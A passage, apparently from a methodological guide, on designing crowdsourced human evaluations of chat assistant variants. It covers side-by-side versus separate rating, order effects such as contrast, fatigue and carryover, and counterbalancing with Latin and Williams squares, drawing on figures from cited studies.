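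Given these results, the separate groups are a more likely cause of the GPT-2 result than the separate screens. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options one after another still remember the earlier ones, so their judgments fall between fully separate and fully joint evaluation. A within-subjects study that shows one output at a time therefore has some of the benefit of showing outputs together.

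### Whether workers agree more about pairs

Many researchers prefer side-by-side comparisons because workers seem to agree more about them. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, tested this on answers composed from search results. For each of 65 topics, people wrote three answers and the model GPT-4o wrote three. The researchers recruited 420 workers on Prolific, who read two answers at a time and chose the better one on seven qualities, such as breadth of coverage and ease of following. Five workers judged each pair.

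Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.19 at first. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how competent each worker was and removed roughly the lowest quarter, which raised agreement to 0.41. In a separate pilot, workers rated single answers on a four-point scale, and agreement was 0.21 after the same kind of correction.

The difference between 0.41 and 0.21 probably overstates the advantage of pairs. The pilot covered only 47 answers and used a different kind of response scale. Alpha also treats differences in leniency as disagreement. If one worker rates two answers 2 and 3 and another rates them 3 and 4, their ratings differ on both answers, but they agree about which is better. In a within-subjects comparison, where the same workers rate every system, leniency cancels out, so the comparison can be precise even when agreement on separate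 ratings is low.

Comparing answers in pairs also helped little when the answers were similar. For about a fifth of the pairs, the five workers reached no majority on most of the qualities. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and agreed little better than chance. Variants of one assistant may often produce pairs this hard to judge. Judging every pair of the four variants also takes more work, because each prompt needs six comparisons instead of four separate ratings.

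### Several outputs on one screen

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested side-by-side rating in which raters score each output instead of choosing between them. They used English-to-Japanese translations by nine machine systems and a human. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100, with one to four translations of the same text on the screen. In the table, a segment is roughly a paragraph, and the last two columns give the average difference between two scores for the same translation.

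| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Difference between two translators | Difference when one translator scored it twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

The researchers recommend three per screen, which cut the time per segment by 31% and gave the best agreement between translators. But the translators were no more consistent with themselves at three than at one, and they marked about a fifth fewer errors, so some of the time saved may come from less thorough checking.

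The team with the chat assistant may not save as much time. A translator evaluating three translations on one screen has to read and understand the source text only once instead of three times. A worker can read "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" in a couple of seconds, so reading it once instead of four times saves little, and the four answers take just as long to read on one screen as on four. The translators were also professionals with detailed instructions, and most of them said they could handle two or three translations at once. Crowd workers may tire or start skimming sooner.

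### How a strong neighbour changes a score

Scores for texts shown on the same screen are not independent. Zouhar and colleagues found that the same translation scored about half a point lower out of 100, on average, when the other translations on the screen were stronger than when they were weaker. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on how many translations were on the screen and how the researchers measured their strength. They call the practical impact negligible because it is smaller than the differences between systems' averages and because they randomised which translations shared a screen.

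The first reason doesn't hold for systems that are close together. With three translations per screen, the ten systems' averages ran from 64.5 to 83.2, but six of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were smaller than 1.4 points. The top two systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb, were 0.6 points apart, and two in the middle were 0.1 apart. An effect of half a point to 1.4 points could change the order of any of these close pairs if it affected only one of the two systems.

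Choosing at random which systems appear together works much better. Over many screens, two systems of similar quality then appear beside almost the same mix of other systems, so the effect lowers both scores by about the same amount. But if the team always showed B beside a weak A, and C beside a strong D, B could score as much as 1.4 points out of 100 higher than an equally good C. On a seven-point scale that is 0.08 points, as large as the standard error of the 80-worker within-subjects study. The effect might be larger for workers who have only a vague idea of what each score means and so rely more on the comparison.

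If every screen shows all four variants, equally good variants are judged beside equally good alternatives. The effect can then exaggerate a real difference, because the best variant appears only beside weaker ones, but it shouldn't reverse the order of two variants. Scores still depend on which other variants are shown, so B's average from this study is not comparable with its average from a later study in which a stronger variant E has replaced A.

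### Differences that users would never notice

A common objection to side-by-side screens is that they make small differences look important. Psychologists call this distinction bias. People who compare two options directly tend to overestimate how differently the options will make them feel once they have only one. Anvari and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original experiments. In the first, people who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 overestimated the difference in happiness, as the original study had found. *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists the replication's overall result as mixed.

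Whether side-by-side screens exaggerate differences between texts is less clear. Karpinska and colleagues found larger gaps side by side, but Song and colleagues found that the overall evaluations of systems didn't change. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst averages shrank from 22.4 points with one translation per screen to 18.7 points with three. This may be because translators in all four layouts saw every system's version of a text, so even those with one translation per screen knew how much the versions varied. The workers rating GPT-2's stories alone, by contrast, had no human story from the task to compare them with.

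A difference that raters notice only side by side, such as a slightly warmer tone, may not matter to users who see one variant. But someone whose answer leaves out the warning to keep a stained shirt out of the dryer ends up with a permanent stain, even if they never see a better answer. For accuracy and completeness, a side-by-side comparison can reveal harm that raters would miss if they saw only one answer. For tone and enjoyment, ratings from people who see one answer at a time are closer to what the team wants to know.

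Long conversations are hard to show side by side. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes sending each person's prompt to both models, then asking the person to rate one of the two responses, chosen at random. The analysis also uses features of the response the person didn't see. If each person sends only one prompt, this is a comparison of separate groups and has the same weakness. If the same person sends many prompts, and the model is chosen at random each time, that person judges both models by one standard without seeing two responses together.

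## How the order of presentation changes ratings

When the same workers rate all four variants, they judge them by one standard, but the order in which they read the answers can affect their ratings. If one variant tends to come late or follow a particular other variant, its average rating changes for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### Kinds of order effect

| Effect | What happens | Trace in the ratings |
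|---|---|---|
| Practice | Workers learn the task and settle into the scale | Ratings shift over the first few outputs, and workers miss fewer planted errors later on |
| Fatigue | Workers read less carefully as they go | Late ratings come faster, repeat the same number more often and agree less with other workers' |
| Contrast | An output looks worse after a good one and better after a bad one | Ratings are lower after strong outputs |
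| Assimilation | A rating moves towards the one before it | Ratings are higher after highly rated outputs |
| Anchoring on early outputs | The first few outputs set the standard for the rest | Workers who happened to start with strong outputs rate everything later differently |
| Preference for a screen position | Workers favour, say, the left-hand output | One position wins more than half the time, even though researchers assigned positions at random |

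Contrast and assimilation are harder to cancel out than practice and fatigue because they depend on which outputs a worker has already rated, rather than how many.

Contrast and assimilation can also occur together. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* describes a 1968 experiment in which people judged the loudness of a series of sounds. Their judgments moved towards the sound they had just heard, but away from the sounds two to five places back. A worker who has just rated an answer 7 out of 7 may lean towards another high number while finding the next answer weak by comparison. The two effects would partly cancel, so earlier ratings may influence later ones even when the correlation between neighbouring ratings is near zero.

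### How one rating affects the next

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in existing crowdsourced data. They predicted each rating from the same worker's preceding rating and an expert's rating of the current item:

current rating = b0 + b1 × preceding rating + b2 × expert rating + noise

The expert rating stands in for the item's true quality. If workers judge each item independently, b1 is zero. A positive b1 suggests assimilation, while a negative one suggests contrast or, in yes/no tasks, the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who has just answered "yes" feels that a "no" is due.

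The sign of b1 differed between tasks. In one yes/no task, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in a second they judged which of two events came first. After Mathur and colleagues excluded workers who always gave the same answer, b1 was -0.19 in the first task and -0.51 in the second, so the odds of a given answer were about 17% and 40% lower if the worker had just given it. In a third task, workers scored news headlines for six emotions and for how positive they were. The better workers showed no reliable effect in this task, possibly because each worker gave six other scores between two ratings of the same emotion.

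The fourth task, rating machine translations, is the closest to rating a chat assistant. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how much of the meaning a translation had kept. At least 15 workers completed each of the 12 HITs, which had 100 items each. Because workers use the slider differently, Mathur and colleagues converted each worker's scores to standard deviations from that worker's mean. Here b1 was positive, at 0.03 for good workers and 0.19 for workers whose scores had failed the quality checks. Among good workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of the HIT to 0.015 in the last third, probably because they relied more on the preceding score before they got used to the scale.

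Mathur and colleagues found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when they followed a high-scored item than when they followed a low-scored one. If a worker's ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, that is 0.18 points, more than half of the 0.3-point difference that the chat assistant team might hope to detect.

The gap of 0.18 is larger than the regression implies. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the top third averages about 2.2 standard deviations above the bottom third, so a b1 of 0.03 predicts a gap of about 0.07. The regression probably understates the effect because it used the average score of at least 15 workers as "true quality", rather than an expert rating. Those workers had all read the items in the same order, so their average already contained part of the order effect. The comparison of thirds doesn't adjust for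 quality at all, so the gap would also widen if good translations happened to follow good ones in these 12 HITs.

### Why averaging 15 workers did not help

Averaging over more workers reduced the gap only from 0.18 with one worker per translation to 0.14 with five, 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with 15.

Averaging removes errors that differ from one worker to the next. In this dataset, the researchers shuffled the items once for each HIT and gave every worker the same shuffled list. If translation 37 was excellent, all 15 workers read translation 38 straight after it and tended to score it too high. Averaging in more workers with the same list would not have removed this error.

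Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that each translation follows a good item for some workers and a bad one for others. With 15 separate orders and an effect of the size they found, order would typically shift a translation's average rating by about 0.02 standard deviations.

Giving each worker a different order has a small drawback, because workers who read in different orders disagree more. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Each annotator had a different random order, so the researchers suspect that order explains some of the disagreement. The drawback is usually worth accepting when comparing systems, because adding workers reduces the effect of disagreement but not of a bias they share from reading in the same order.

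The shared order mattered less for comparing whole translation systems. Each HIT mixed the systems at random, so every system's outputs followed good and bad items about equally often, and Mathur and colleagues did not expect the rankings to change much. But they point out that someone could inflate a system's score by always placing its outputs after good ones. The chat assistant team could do this by accident if every worker reads the four answers to each prompt in the order A, B, C, D, because B would always follow A and no other variant would.

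### Contrast between answers from language models

A much larger test comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. Because the site chose which models each visitor saw, the researchers could test whether seeing a strong model's answer made the visitor's next vote harsher.

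Visitors did not judge answers more harshly after seeing a stronger model. Across 916,214 votes, a previous model that was 100 rating points stronger, enough to win about 64% of the time, lowered the chance of a "both are bad" vote by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. Any true increase was therefore at most about 0.07 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 17%. But visitors could have cast their previous vote days earlier, on an unrelated prompt. Someone who reads four answers about red wine in a row can compare them far more directly, so contrast could still be a problem in the team's study.

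Earlier items can also help people judge correctly. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) had one group of workers rate clips from spoken monologues in random order and another rate each monologue's clips in sequence. The second group rated the speakers' mood as slightly more positive (5.37 against 5.26), and their ratings were closer to the speakers' own. If the team evaluates multi-turn conversations, it should shuffle whole conversations and keep the turns in order.

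### Changes over a session

Workers may also become stricter, more lenient or less careful as they go. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 Prolific members in the US, who each read 50 tweets and marked hate speech and offensive language. Workers were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive. These effects are small, given that workers marked about 30% of all tweets as hate speech and just over half as offensive. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause but note that their data can't rule out other explanations.

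The study has the same weakness as the translation data, because all 15 people who labelled a batch saw it in the same order. With 3,000 tweets in batches of 50, each position contained only 60 different tweets, and more of the hateful ones may have landed early by chance. The reported standard errors are about what 44,550 independent labels would give. If people had been almost unanimous about each tweet, the correct standard errors would be nearly four times as large, and neither trend would be statistically significant. People do disagree about tweets, so the correct standard errors are between those two values, and the evidence for a decline is weaker than the reported ones suggest.

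Other studies show practice and fatigue more directly:

- In *DialFork* (2026), people checked whether conversational agents had carried out certain instructions. They wrongly confirmed 33% of the instructions that the agents had not followed in the first third of the task, 22% in the middle third and 17% in the last. They received feedback after each conversation, which crowd workers rarely get, so ordinary practice effects may be smaller.
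- *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people who labelled texts over several batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was clear for only two of the three people, and agreement fell most steeply in those late batches.

The average rating or accuracy across workers can hide changes like these, because it may stay flat throughout if some workers improve while others tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) followed individuals who each labelled 200 images. One of them improved at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session, and then declined before partly recovering.

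Showing workers a few outputs twice, without telling them, can reveal whether each worker's ratings drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used this check with two annotators who judged whether passages in research papers were annoying. Of 80 repeated items, one annotator gave 61 the same label both times and the other gave 67 the same label. Few of the changes were into or out of "annoying". One annotator used "annoying" more often in a second batch, labelled on a different day, than in the first. Because the items came in random order, such a shift affects all groups of papers alike and does little harm to comparisons between them.

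Raters' standards can also drift over months. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share did not change in 2024. If variant A is rated in spring and variant B in autumn, a difference between their averages could therefore come from drift rather than from the variants. If B arrives late, it is safer to have workers rate A again alongside it.

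### Anchors and first impressions

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested anchoring with 77 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers rated responses from three chatbots for readability and coherence, and could enter any number. About half also saw a reference response with a score of 100.

The anchor pulled ratings towards 100. When both questions were on one screen, the average rating was 72.94 with the anchor and 58.92 without it. When each question had its own screen, the averages were 69.02 and 61.25. The anchor also tended to make workers more consistent with one another. With both questions on one screen, consistency in readability ratings rose from 0.74 to 0.92. Santhanam and colleagues warn that this may reflect a shared pull towards 100 rather than better judgment. The anchor may also have given workers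 a common unit of measurement, since on a scale with no limits, one worker's 50 may mean the same as another's 80.

This experiment is often relevant to order effects but doesn't test one directly. The reference stayed on screen throughout, so the results don't show that the first output a worker reads sets the standard for later ones. The analysis also pooled the three chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the anchor changed their ranking.

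*Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested the effect of early impressions more directly. People checked an AI system's suggested entries for tables of emissions data, and the accuracy of the suggestions on the first three screens made no difference to their work on the next seven. Workers rating helpfulness may rely more on first impressions because, unlike these entries, helpfulness ratings have no correct answer to check against.

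If early outputs set a worker's standard, they distort results more in a between-subjects study than in a within-subjects study. Everyone in D's between-subjects group starts with D, whereas workers in a within-subjects study rate every system, so each worker's generosity or strictness cancels out when the systems are compared.

### Preference for a position on the screen

With side-by-side rating, workers may favour whichever answer they read first or last. Gienapp and colleagues had Prolific workers compare pairs of answers composed from search results, and had separate workers judge 377 of the pairs in the reverse order. They reasoned that if order mattered, workers who saw a pair in the same order would agree more than a mixture of workers who saw it in both orders. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.18 in one order, 0.20 in the other and 0.18 for the mixture. It was also similar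 in the first and second halves of each questionnaire (0.19 and 0.20). Gienapp and colleagues concluded that the judgments were robust to order.

But this test could miss a large position preference. Suppose all the pairs are equally good and every worker picks the first answer 60% of the time. Two workers who see the same order agree on 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), and two who see opposite orders agree on 48%. Alpha subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it is zero within each order and only slightly lower, about -0.004, for a mixture of five workers per order. Comparing the two halves of the questionnaire has a similar problem, because workers can change their standards together without agreeing any less.

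Counting how often each position wins is simpler and more sensitive. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favored the second position, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The data can't distinguish these explanations, but assigning positions at random would have ruled out the latter.

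*PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped. Human raters were over 90% consistent on average and showed no preference for either position. Language models used as judges can show a much stronger position preference. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges chose whichever response came first in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in both orders for 4.2%. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), by contrast, three AI judges favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. The evidence for a position preference in people is weaker, but positions are still worth randomising because it takes little effort.

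### Two equally good systems that look different

Suppose variants A and B both deserve an average rating of 5. Every worker rates a block of answers from A and then a block from B, and fatigue lowers ratings by 0.2 points with each block after the first. A averages 5.0 and B averages 4.8. With the standard error of 0.08 from the 80-worker study, the team would report a statistically significant difference in quality that doesn't exist. If every worker rated four equally good variants in the order A, B, C, D, then D would average 4.4, 0.6 points below A.

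Counterbalancing cancels this kind of drift, as explained earlier. With half the workers starting on each variant, both average 4.9.

Now suppose there is no fatigue, but A's answers are long and thorough, so B's shorter answers seem thin to anyone who has just read A. B's rating drops by 0.4 points when it comes second, while A's rating is the same in either position. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes a similar problem in drug trials, where a drug's lingering effect can make a later placebo look effective, but a placebo has no lingering effect on the drug's results.

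| Order | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | A: 5.0 | B: 4.6 |
| B then A | B: 5.0 | A: 5.0 |

When equal numbers of workers see each order, A averages 5.0 and B averages 4.8. The 0.2 difference is false, and it is half of the 0.4 that B loses when it comes second, as Liu and Zhang's rule predicts. Only the first blocks give the correct averages, 5.0 for both A and B.

Mixing the variants within each worker's sequence reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If a worker rates five answers from each of the four variants in random order, an answer from B comes right after one from A a quarter of the time. If only the preceding answer matters, B then loses 0.1 points on average instead of 0.2. B loses more if workers remember A's thoroughness for longer.

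### Checks to run on the ratings

**Mean rating by position.** The team should plot the average rating at each position, from first to twentieth. Every variant should appear equally often at each position, or the plot will mix differences in quality with effects of order. The plot should include only workers who finished, because otherwise the later averages come from a smaller and perhaps more patient group. With 80 workers and the illustrative values used earlier, the difference between the average ratings for the first five and last five positions has a standard error of about 0.07 points, so a drift of 0.2 would usually be detectable. A flat line suggests only that the average worker's ratings don't drift, so the team should also check individual workers' rating times and runs of identical ratings.

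To test for a **system-by-order interaction**, the team checks whether the difference between A and B depends on how early workers rate them. The team calculates A minus B using only first blocks, then again using only second blocks. In the fatigue example with balanced orders, the difference is zero both times. In the example where workers rate B lower after rating A, it is zero in the first blocks and 0.4 in the second.

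If the team compares A's lead among workers who started with A to its lead among those who started with B, it can't tell harmless fatigue from harmful carryover, because both can produce the same gap. In the fatigue example, A leads by 0.2 in the first group and trails by 0.2 in the second, a gap of 0.4. In the carryover example, A leads by 0.4 in the first group and ties with B in the second, which is also a gap of 0.4.

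*StepWrite* (2025) shows another error, which is to treat a possible difference between tools as an order effect. Twenty-five people each used three writing tools. The researchers discarded everyone's first session and compared the remaining sessions according to which tool people had started with. People who started with a dictation tool reported a much lower workload in those later sessions (1.17 out of 10) than people who started with StepWrite (4.24). The researchers interpreted this as a short-lived effect of the first tool. But the people who started with dictation had only StepWrite and ChatGPT left to use, while those who started with StepWrite still had to use dictation, so the difference could simply mean that dictation is harder work.

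Even the right comparison often has too little power to detect carryover, as in the earlier 36-worker example. *ParallelPilot* (2026) compared the first and second sessions of 16 people, found no significant differences, and noted that a sample this small doesn't rule out learning or carryover. With 16 people, a test like this can reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger.

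The team can also compare the variants using only each worker's first block. With 80 workers, 20 start with each variant and rate five of its answers, so the difference between two variants has a standard error of about 0.28 points, compared with 0.08 for the full data. This estimate is precise enough to detect a large reversal but not to confirm a difference of 0.3 points. If workers see the variants mixed together instead of in blocks, only each worker's first rating is free of carryover, and the standard error rises to about 0.37 points.

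Adding a carryover term to the statistical model doesn't avoid this loss of precision. In one set of simulated two-period drug trials with no carryover in *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors*, including the term cut power from 46% to 14%, about the same power as a simple comparison of two separate groups.

A first-block result that differs from the full result doesn't prove carryover. If B is rated 0.1 below A in the first blocks and 0.5 below later, contrast with A may have unfairly lowered B's ratings, or workers may have learned from A what a complete answer contains. Reading some of B's low-rated answers is the quickest way to find out which.

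For a study that mixes the variants, the team can adapt the regression that Mathur and colleagues used by predicting each rating from other workers' average rating of the preceding answer, instead of the worker's own rating of it. A generous worker gives high ratings one after another, which looks like assimilation. Subtracting each worker's mean removes that problem, but with 20 ratings per worker it produces a correlation of about -0.05 between neighbouring ratings even when order has no effect. That correlation is larger in magnitude than the effect Mathur and colleagues found among good workers.

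## Choosing the design and assigning systems, prompts and orders to workers

A check for order effects can only find problems after the team has paid for the ratings, so the team has to choose a design, divide the outputs into lists, and decide the order within each list before recruiting anyone. It also needs a way to assign the lists to workers at random, which crowdsourcing platforms don't normally provide.

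### Four designs

| Design | Question it answers | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Between subjects | How do people rate a variant when it is the only one they see? | Too few workers to detect a difference of the size that matters |
| Within subjects, different prompts for each variant | Which variant do the same people rate higher over a range of prompts? | Reading one variant strongly changes how workers rate another |
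| Within subjects, side by side on the same prompt | Which answer to this prompt is better? | Outputs too long to compare on one screen, or an interest in what users notice without a comparison |
| Within subjects in blocks, with the first block also analysed between subjects | Does the difference also appear among people who have seen only one variant? | Too few workers in each first block for a useful estimate |

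The between-subjects design suits a product whose users will see only one version. Schuff and colleagues also suggest it when each interaction takes a long time. If workers had to chat with an assistant for 20 minutes before rating it, a within-subjects study of four variants would take each worker 80 minutes, and few would finish.

The second design is a good default for the chat assistant because the team wants to release one of four variants and has enough prompts that no worker needs to see the same prompt twice. If accuracy or completeness matters most, the side-by-side design is better, for the reasons given earlier.

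With the fourth design, the team can use each worker's first block to check its own data for the kind of disagreement between designs that Charness and colleagues describe, but estimates from first blocks alone are imprecise. With 128 workers, 32 start with each variant and rate five of its outputs. Under the illustrative values used earlier, the standard error of a difference between variants is then 0.22 points, compared with 0.06 for the full data. Reducing the first-block standard error to 0.1 would take about 600 workers. In a smaller study, the team should decide in advance to base its conclusion on the full data.

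### When to give each worker only one system

Van der Lee and colleagues say that a between-subjects design is preferable when researchers expect order effects and are comparing many systems. If every worker rates every system, each extra system lengthens the task and multiplies the possible orders. Schuff and colleagues add that people are often unwilling to join long studies, while a between-subjects design can include any number of systems if the budget allows.

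A between-subjects design needs a larger budget to reach the same precision. For the chat assistant, 128 workers who each rate five outputs from every variant give a standard error of 0.06. A between-subjects design needs about 1,500 workers to match that if each rates five outputs. If every worker also spends two paid minutes on the instructions, a university would pay about $2,300 for the between-subjects design, compared with $580 for the within-subjects design.

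The between-subjects design does worse relative to the within-subjects design as systems are added. The next table shows the standard error of a difference between two systems, still with 128 workers and 20 ratings per worker. The last column shows how much order effects would have to bias the within-subjects difference for the between-subjects estimate to typically be closer to the truth.

| Systems | Within subjects | Between subjects | Bias at which between subjects becomes better |
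|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

A bias of 0.19 points is possible, but it is as large as the bias from the strong contrast effect in the earlier example. The table also favors the between-subjects design because it assumes that separate groups rate by the same standard. However, recruiting more workers reduces random error without reducing bias, so a team that can afford thousands of workers has more reason to follow van der Lee's advice.

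The advice also fits older studies better than crowdsourced ones. When every rater saw every output, comparing ten systems took a much longer session than comparing four. A crowd worker can rate 20 outputs whether there are four systems or ten, by rating five outputs from each of the four or two from each of the ten. The advice is still sound when carryover is likely to be strong and one-sided, or when rating even two systems would take too long.

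The between-subjects design needs many workers per system. Van der Lee and colleagues proposed that each judge rate only one system. Bojic, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework*, reverse this advice, saying that "limiting the evaluation to one judge per system" should be enough when researchers suspect order effects. With one judge per system, researchers cannot tell a better system from a more generous judge. Under the illustrative values, differences in judges' leniency and taste alone would give a standard error of 1.1 points, however many outputs each judge rated.

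Van der Lee and colleagues also list less demanding precautions. Researchers can begin with a practice trial that includes very good and very bad outputs, shorten the task, or vary the order.

### Ways to order the outputs

Suppose each worker rates four blocks of five outputs, one block per variant. The team can order the blocks in four ways.

| Scheme | Orders needed for four variants | What it balances |
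|---|---|---|
| A fresh shuffle for each worker | Any number | Position and preceding variants, but only on average |
| Full counterbalancing | 24 | Position and everything that came before |
| Latin square | 4 | Position |
| Williams square | 4 | Position and the immediately preceding variant |

**A fresh shuffle** is the easiest to program, and van der Lee and colleagues think it is sufficient in most cases. But exact balance helps small studies more than large ones. Suppose fatigue lowers ratings by 0.2 points with each block. By chance, A will come early slightly more often than B, or the reverse. With 8 workers, this typically shifts the difference between their ratings by 0.13 points. With 128 workers, the typical shift is 0.03 points, which is small compared with the standard error of 0.06.

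**Full counterbalancing** uses every possible order equally often. Four variants have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so the team would need 120 or 144 workers instead of 128. Five variants have 120 orders, six have 720, and the 20 individual outputs have more than two quintillion. Van der Lee and colleagues call full counterbalancing the best way to reduce order effects, but note that it quickly becomes expensive. They suggest grouping items into sets and counterbalancing the sets, as this design does with its blocks.

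**A Latin square** is a grid in which each variant appears once in every row and once in every column. If the rows are orders and the columns are positions, four orders are enough to put each of four variants in each position equally often, so fatigue affects them all equally. The simplest version moves the first letter to the end each time: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC.

But in that square, B comes straight after A in three of the four orders, and A never comes straight after B. In the earlier carryover example, B lost 0.4 points when workers had just read A, so this square would lower B's average score by 0.3 points. A fresh shuffle works better against this kind of effect, because it would put B straight after A only a quarter of the time and lower its average by only 0.1 points.

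**A Williams square** is a Latin square that also balances which variant comes just before which. One such square uses these four orders:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C | AB, BD, DC |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | BC, CA, AD |
| 3 | C | D | B | A | CD, DB, BA |
| 4 | D | A | C | B | DA, AC, CB |

Each position contains all four letters, so the grid is a Latin square. Four variants can form 12 ordered pairs, because any of the four can come first and any of the other three second. The last column lists 12 pairs with no repeats, so each possible pair occurs once. With 128 workers, 32 follow each order, so each variant comes immediately after each of the others for 32 workers.

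The statistician E. J. Williams set out the method in 1949 in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. For an even number of systems, the method needs as many orders as systems, and for an odd number it needs twice as many, so four systems need four orders and five need ten.

Counting the neighbouring pairs in a square before using it can show that it is unbalanced. In a forum thread, *different ranks/levels of William design?*, a reviewer of a trial protocol describes suggesting ABCD, BADC, CDAB, DCBA as a balanced alternative to the protocol's square, but A is never next to C in these orders, and B is never next to D. *crossdes-package* (2013) describes software for the statistics program R that can build a Williams square and check whether a given set of orders is balanced.

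Side-by-side studies need to vary both the order of the prompts and the arrangement of the answers on each screen. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* randomised both for workers who answered five preference questions about each of four scenarios. With four answers on a screen, the team could use the rows of the Williams square as left-to-right arrangements.

### Order effects that balancing leaves behind

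One-sided carryover, where only B's ratings are lowered by following A, remains under all four schemes. With a Williams square or full counterbalancing, B's average rating still drops by 0.1 points, the same as with a fresh shuffle.

Carryover can favour one variant even when it affects all the others equally. Suppose A is so thorough that whatever comes next looks 0.4 points worse. B, C and D each follow A in a quarter of the orders, so each loses 0.1 points on average, while A loses nothing because it never follows itself. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* describes a strongly balanced design, in which each condition also follows itself. This design repeats the last block, so ABCD becomes ABCDD. The repeat lengthens the task by a quarter, and each worker rates one variant twice as often as the others.

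A Williams square also doesn't balance effects that last longer than one block. In the square above, workers sometimes read D two blocks after A, but never C. According to Penn State, researchers usually assume that these longer effects are negligible if the immediate ones are. That assumption may be less safe for raters who remember an excellent answer than for patients whose bodies have had time to clear a drug. Williams showed that 12 orders are enough to balance four conditions for the effects of all earlier conditions, provided that those effects simply add together.

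*Response drift across frontier large language models* ordered responses with a balanced Latin square and capped sessions at 60 ratings. The paper states that this design spread any remaining fatigue or order effects uniformly across models and questions. This is reasonable for fatigue, but if one model's answers made the next model's look worse, the square would not have spread that harm evenly.

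### Mixing the systems or showing them in blocks

The team can also drop the blocks and shuffle all 20 outputs together. A's thoroughness then lowers the ratings of other answers from A almost as often as those of the other variants. In a random sequence of 20, an answer from B comes straight after one from A 25% of the time, and an answer from A does so 20% of the time. If reading an answer from A lowers the rating of the next answer only, by 0.4 points, B's average falls by 0.10 and A's by 0.08. The false difference is 0.02 points, compared with 0.1 when the effect lasts through the whole next block. Shuffling doesn't shrink the difference in this way if the effect lowers only B's ratings.

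Mixing also spreads fatigue more evenly across systems within each worker's session. If ratings fall by 0.04 points per output (0.2 per block of five), chance differences in the systems' positions typically shift the comparison by only 0.01 points with 128 workers. Mixing also makes it harder for workers to guess the study's purpose.

Blocks are better in some cases:

- The team wants to analyse the first block separately.
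- The quality in question takes several answers to judge, such as a consistent personality or a habit of repeating the same opening phrase.
- Each output is a long conversation, so switching between variants would be confusing.

A small study can use rounds to get both mixing and exact balance. Each round contains one output from every variant, ordered by a row of the Williams square. The team should choose a new row at random for each round. If a worker repeated the row ABDC five times, every round after the first would put A straight after C. Across all four rows, the pairs A and C and B and D would then be neighbours almost twice as often as the other pairs.

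With 128 workers, it is enough to shuffle all 20 outputs afresh for each worker, as Mathur and colleagues recommend.

### Sixteen lists for 80 prompts

The team also has to rotate the variants over the prompts, so that no variant gets more than its share of easy ones.

The team first shuffles its 80 prompts and divides them into four sets of 20. It then divides each set into four groups of five. Every worker rates one set, with a different variant answering each group. The first set produces four lists:

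| List | Prompts 1–5 | Prompts 6–10 | Prompts 11–15 | Prompts 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

This is the simple Latin square again. It does no harm here because it determines which variant answers each prompt and doesn't affect the order in which workers read the answers. Lists 5 to 16 come from the other three sets in the same way.

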